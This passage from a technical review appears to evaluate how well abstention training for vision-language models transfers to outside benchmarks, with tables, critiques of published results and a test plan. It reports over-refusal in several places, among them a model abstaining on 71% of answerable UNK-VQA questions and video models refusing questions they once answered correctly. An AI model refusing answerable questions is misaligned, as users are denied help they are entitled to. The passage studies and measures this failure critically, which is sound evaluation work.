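| Qwen-VL-Chat, synthetic | 60.7 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, both | 59.7 | 99.2 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary | 36.6 | 47.4 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 51.9 | 76.9 |
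| LLaVA-1.5-7B, synthetic | 47.7 | 95.4 | 73.6 | 78.8 | 54.1 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, both | 49.1 | 98.7 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 54.4 | 77.4 |

The most impressive-looking result, LLaVA's rise from 47.4 to 95.4 on TDIUC, is easy to overrate because all of those questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains would score 100. The questions must also be fairly easy to reject, since Qwen-VL-Chat scored 95.1 without any training on abstention, even though it did no better than constant abstention on Chandu and colleagues' own test.

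Chandu and colleagues also present TDIUC's absurd questions as a type that their dataset doesn't explicitly cover, but the largest class in their dataset asks about objects that aren't in the picture too. So the TDIUC results are better evidence that the training transfers to data built another way than that it transfers to another kind of uncertainty. They are still useful because TDIUC's photographs are unedited, so the model can't be relying on smears left by inpainting.

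The LLaVA model trained on both datasets is the best evidence that the training did more than make models refuse more often. It scored 98.7 on TDIUC and 77.4 on VQAv2, slightly higher than the model trained on ordinary data alone. If it had started refusing many ordinary questions, its VQAv2 score should have fallen. It seems to have learned to reject questions about absent objects and keep answering the rest.

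UNK-VQA is a harder test because it includes answerable questions. Qwen-VL-Chat trained on synthetic data scored 19 points higher than the untrained model and 23 points higher than the one trained on ordinary data. In the copy of UNK-VQA that He and Chen used, 53.8% of the questions are unanswerable. If Chandu and colleagues' sample had a similar mix, a model that always abstained would score about 54. Qwen-VL-Chat trained on synthetic data scored about seven points above that, and both versions of LLaVA trained on synthetic data scored below it. The mix may differ because Chandu and colleagues left out the ambiguous category.

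Models that behave very differently could also score 60.7. With that mix, a model would get this score by abstaining on every unanswerable question and getting only 15% of the answerable ones right, or by abstaining on 80% of the unanswerable questions and getting 38% of the answerable ones right. Publishing the two rates separately would show which case is closer.

UNK-VQA's questions and images come from VQAv2, which also supplied some of the synthetic training data. UNK-VQA and the training data could share images, so anyone repeating this test should remove duplicates first.

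### Gains and losses on ordinary questions

Most of the improvement on POPE also occurs without the synthetic data. Qwen-VL-Chat rose from 81.3 to 86.3 with the synthetic data, but ordinary data alone took it to 85.6. On MMHal-Bench, the seventh benchmark, the hallucination rate fell from 41% to 38%. This change is too small to interpret, since the benchmark has only 96 questions and the difference is about three replies.

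Qwen-VL-Chat's score on AMBER fell instead, from 87.7 to 81.3. Chandu and colleagues suspect that this is because their dataset has no unanswerable questions about the attributes and relations of absent objects. But adding ordinary data, which wasn't designed to supply such questions, raised the score to 85.9 and LLaVA's score above its original level. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on one narrow task gets worse at others, including yes/no questions, which the prompt for edited images excluded.

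LLaVA scored 50.0 on VQAv2 when trained on the synthetic data alone, compared with 76.9 for the version that had ordinary instruction training. The lower score reflects the lack of that training rather than damage to a finished model. Teaching an existing model to abstain would probably cause a loss closer to Qwen-VL-Chat's three points, which mixing in ordinary data removed.

VQAv2 is a lenient test of what the mixture preserves, because LLaVA's ordinary training data includes VQAv2 questions. Chandu and colleagues excluded those questions from their test sample, but the model had still trained on others in the same format. Its ability to read small print or solve geometry problems might have suffered more, and such skills need their own tests.

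Training on the synthetic data improved scores only slightly on VizWiz, the most realistic benchmark in the table, by 1.6 points for Qwen-VL-Chat and 2.2 for LLaVA. The score combines answering and abstaining, so the gains might come from the models refusing more often.

### Rep2Act outside its own benchmark

Rep2Act, which trains a model to decide whether to answer before it replies, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's action accuracy on VAD-R from 56.7% to 86.3%. The gains outside VAD-R were much smaller, from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen conclude that the method "generalizes effectively to out-of-distribution data".

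Both benchmarks have nearly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model that always answers or always abstains gets about half the decisions right. Always answering scores 51.1% on TUBench, and always abstaining scores 53.8% on UNK-VQA. Rep2Act beat these scores by 5.7 and 1.6 points, respectively.

He and Chen also report the average of the model's recall on answerable and unanswerable questions. That figure, the accuracy and the number of questions of each kind are enough to work out how often the model abstained on each kind.

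| Benchmark and model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Difference | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R: untrained | 13% | 0% | 13 | – |
| VAD-R: Rep2Act | 86% | 13% | 73 | 2.2 |
| TUBench: untrained | 9% | 4% | 5 | 0.4 |
| TUBench: Rep2Act | 22% | 10% | 12 | 0.5 |
| UNK-VQA: untrained | 19% | 13% | 6 | 0.3 |
| UNK-VQA: Rep2Act | 78% | 71% | 7 | 0.2 |

On UNK-VQA, Rep2Act made the model abstain on most of the answerable questions and most of the unanswerable ones. This raised its accuracy because slightly more than half of the questions are unanswerable. The difference between the two abstention rates grew by less than half a point, which is well within sampling error. If most of the questions had been answerable, as they probably are in most applications, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy considerably.

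The result is better on TUBench, where the difference grew by more than seven points, about twice the margin of sampling error. Much of this increase probably still comes from a lower cutoff, since *d*′ hardly changed. A simple classifier that uses the untrained model's scores for its first word separated the two kinds of question about as well as Rep2Act, with an AUROC of 57.1% compared with 57.2%. On VAD-R, Rep2Act's AUROC was 93.0%.

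UNK-VQA's labels may be part of the problem, since Kim, Song and Lim, using an older model, also found its answerable and unanswerable questions almost impossible to separate. But noisy labels don't explain why the model abstains on 71% of the answerable questions in UNK-VQA and only 13% of those in VAD-R. Something about the unfamiliar images or questions must have triggered refusals.

He and Chen also ran TUBench with its official prompts and compared the results with those of commercial models. They emphasize that the 3B model's F1 of 53.3, averaged over the four subsets, beats GPT-4o's 52.2. When F1 is computed on the unanswerable class, a model that always abstains scores 2*u*/(1 + *u*), where *u* is the share of unanswerable questions. Such a model would average 65.4 on the same subsets, higher than any model in the comparison. Average accuracy is more informative here. Rep2Act averaged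 64.9%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model and 66.7% for GPT-4o.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions about tables, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 71.8%, but that subset has a known shortcut, because blank cells show which questions are unanswerable. Average accuracy on the other three subsets rose by only 2.2 points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 71.4% to 68.2%, even though the model was trained on photographs. That drop corresponds to 16 of 500 questions, so it could be chance.

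The trained model was also weak on the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA, which offers three candidate answers and an "unanswerable" option. Rep2Act raised accuracy from 18.7% to 28.2%, but random choice gives 25% and always choosing "unanswerable" should give about 54%. Replies that the program couldn't parse counted as wrong, so some of the errors may be failures to follow the format.

Scores on POPE, GQA and TextVQA (which tests reading text in photographs) changed by less than 0.7 points for both the 3B and 7B models. He and Chen take this as evidence that the method doesn't cause excessive refusal. But they turned off the routing head for these benchmarks after using it on TUBench and UNK-VQA, so they tested a slightly different system. A model can also keep answering familiar questions about clear pictures while refusing most questions that look unusual, which seems to have happened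 on UNK-VQA.

VizWiz can't serve as an outside test for Rep2Act because He and Chen used 1,703 of its questions in training. Builders should choose their outside benchmarks before collecting any training data, because there are few good natural datasets and it is tempting to train on them.

### Video

Abstention training has also worked on videos, though with drawbacks of varying size. In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) took videos with written descriptions and changed one object, attribute or relation in each description. GPT-4 then wrote a question that fitted the changed description but not the video. This produced 30,000 unanswerable training questions, each with a reply that names the mismatch. The researchers added 30,000 answerable questions from another dataset.

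The paper's main contribution to testing is a score called excessive refusal, the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly before training but refuses afterwards. The score excludes refusals that replace wrong answers. Before training, none of the three video models correctly rejected any unanswerable question.

| Model and training method | Newly rejected unanswerable questions | Excessive refusal |
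|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, supervised | 66% | 50% |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 59% | 14% |
| VideoChat2, supervised | 85% | 25% |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 71% | 9% |
| VLM-RLAIF, supervised | 67% | 10% |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 64% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made Video-LLaVA refuse about half of the 144 questions it used to answer correctly. DPO caused far fewer of these refusals, and the model abstained only slightly less often when it should. DPO worked better here than it did with Chandu and colleagues' pairs. Standard accuracy would not have shown this, because the two versions scored 47% and 49%.

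The 300 unanswerable test questions come from the same pipeline as the training data, while the 300 answerable ones come from a separate benchmark, ActivityNet-QA. A model could therefore use question style to decide when to refuse. Yoon and colleagues could check for this by asking each unanswerable question about a second video that does show the answer.

### Medical images

Guessing is riskier in medicine than in most other settings, and medical models often guess. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), a dermatology study, covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, for a diagnosis. The model failed to abstain in 88% of cases and usually diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. When it had to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases.

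The 72% was measured without abstention training, so it is a baseline that a trained model should beat. The test also needs images with an equally large area of healthy skin covered, where the model should still give a diagnosis. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing any image with a covered area.

Before testing abstention in a medical domain, it is worth checking that the model uses the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a suitable test, which replaces a chest X-ray with another that has either the same label or the opposite one. A model that uses the image should mostly keep its answer when the label is the same and change it when the label is the opposite. If the answer stays the same in both cases, the model is probably guessing from the question, in which case its abstentions can't reflect what the image shows.

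Natural unanswerable questions are easy to collect in medicine if the question writers haven't seen the evidence. According to *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), the questions in RadQA, a dataset about written radiology reports, came from the clinical referral, so some had no answer in the report. The same approach would work for images. Doctors could write questions from the referral, and a radiologist could then mark which ones the scan answers.

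### What text-only studies suggest

Text-only language models have been tested this way more often, with mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to abstain struggle to do so in new domains, and that fine-tuning can weaken their ability to abstain.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example of how a rule that suits one benchmark can cause errors on another. Its unanswerable questions are about features added to the game Minecraft after the date of the documents that models can search. Models are allowed to answer from those documents or from their own knowledge. When the researchers gave models a prompt from the RefusalBench benchmark, which told them to use only the supplied documents, the models declined many answerable questions. The researchers tested only prompting, but a model trained to follow such a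 rule could have the same problem.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a 3B model trained with reinforcement learning. The model abstained better on questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition absent from training, with almost no change in answer accuracy. Steering can also carry over to new questions. *Dr. No* used unanswerable mathematics problems to find features for abstention in a text model, and steering with them helped most on other mathematics questions and less on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

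Testing on one outside benchmark is probably not enough to show whether abstention transfers. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers many text datasets, abstention was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers and close to zero on a medical one, so testing on either alone would be very misleading.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a builder has trained a model to read medicine packaging and wants to know how far its abstention carries over. The main score is the difference between abstention recall *r* and false abstention *f*. With *n*<sub>U</sub> unanswerable and *n*<sub>A</sub> answerable questions, its 95% confidence interval extends on each side by about

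1.96 · √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*<sub>U</sub> + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*<sub>A</sub> )

The last column of the table assumes 60% recall and 10% false abstention.

| Test | Material | Size | Interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pipeline | New bottles, with the label facing the camera or the wall | 200 pairs | ±8 |
| Left-out kind | Cropped labels, after retraining without any | 400 pairs | ±6 |
| New domain | Food packets and electricity meters | 400 pairs | ±6 |
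| Another method | An outside benchmark with both kinds of question | 500 of each | ±5 |
| Natural cases | 1,000 consecutive questions from users, labelled by hand | About 200 unanswerable | ±7 |
| Changed format | The new-domain pairs as yes/no questions | 400 pairs | ±6 |

These intervals are too narrow if many questions share an image, because errors on the same image tend to be correlated. Suresh and colleagues therefore compute intervals by resampling whole images rather than single questions, and a builder with contrastive pairs can resample whole pairs.

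Next, the builder compares the trained model with a copy trained on ordinary data. Suppose that on the outside benchmark, the copy abstains on 15% of the unanswerable questions and 3% of the answerable ones, while the trained model abstains on 55% and 10%. The difference is 12 points for the copy and 45 points for the trained model, a gain of 33 points, give or take 6. *d*′ also rises from 0.8 to 1.4, so the trained model is better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

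If it instead abstains on 80% and 55%, the difference is 25 points, still a clear gain of 13 points, give or take 7. But *d*′ has fallen to 0.7, so the whole gain comes from refusing more often. This may be worthwhile if wrong answers are very harmful, but the builder could probably get the same gain by adjusting the original model's cutoff.

Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Ahmed and colleagues' four runs had false abstention rates from 3.5% to 25.0%. With 1,000 questions, the rate for any one run is accurate to about three percentage points, but the interval for the average across runs extends from zero to about 33%. Training five seeds of both the abstention model and the ordinary copy, and publishing the result of each, is better than doubling the size of the test.

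Two thousand questions from benchmarks that resemble neither dataset are enough to detect a loss of about one percentage point in ordinary ability, if exactly one of the two models answers correctly on 5% of them. A small check can find no failures even when the model sometimes fails. None of the models trained by Suresh and colleagues refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, but a model that refuses 1% of such requests would have about a one in six chance of refusing none of them.

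The grader should also count false denials, in which a model says that something doesn't exist when it just can't see it. A user who is told that there is no dose on the bottle won't think to turn it around. Thakur and colleagues score false denials separately from honest abstentions, since a model that has no information about an item has no basis for calling it fictional. In an example from He and Chen, two methods that don't retrain the model answered a question about a distant, blurred billboard by saying there was no billboard. Training on edited photographs could encourage false denials, because most of the target answers say that the object is absent.

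The builder should set the pass thresholds before running any of these tests, and apply the penalties for mistakes to the natural cases, because only those have a realistic mix. If *d*′ is high everywhere but false abstention is too common among real users, moving the cutoff may be enough. If *d*′ drops sharply on cropped labels or electricity meters, moving the cutoff won't help, and the training data needs examples of them.
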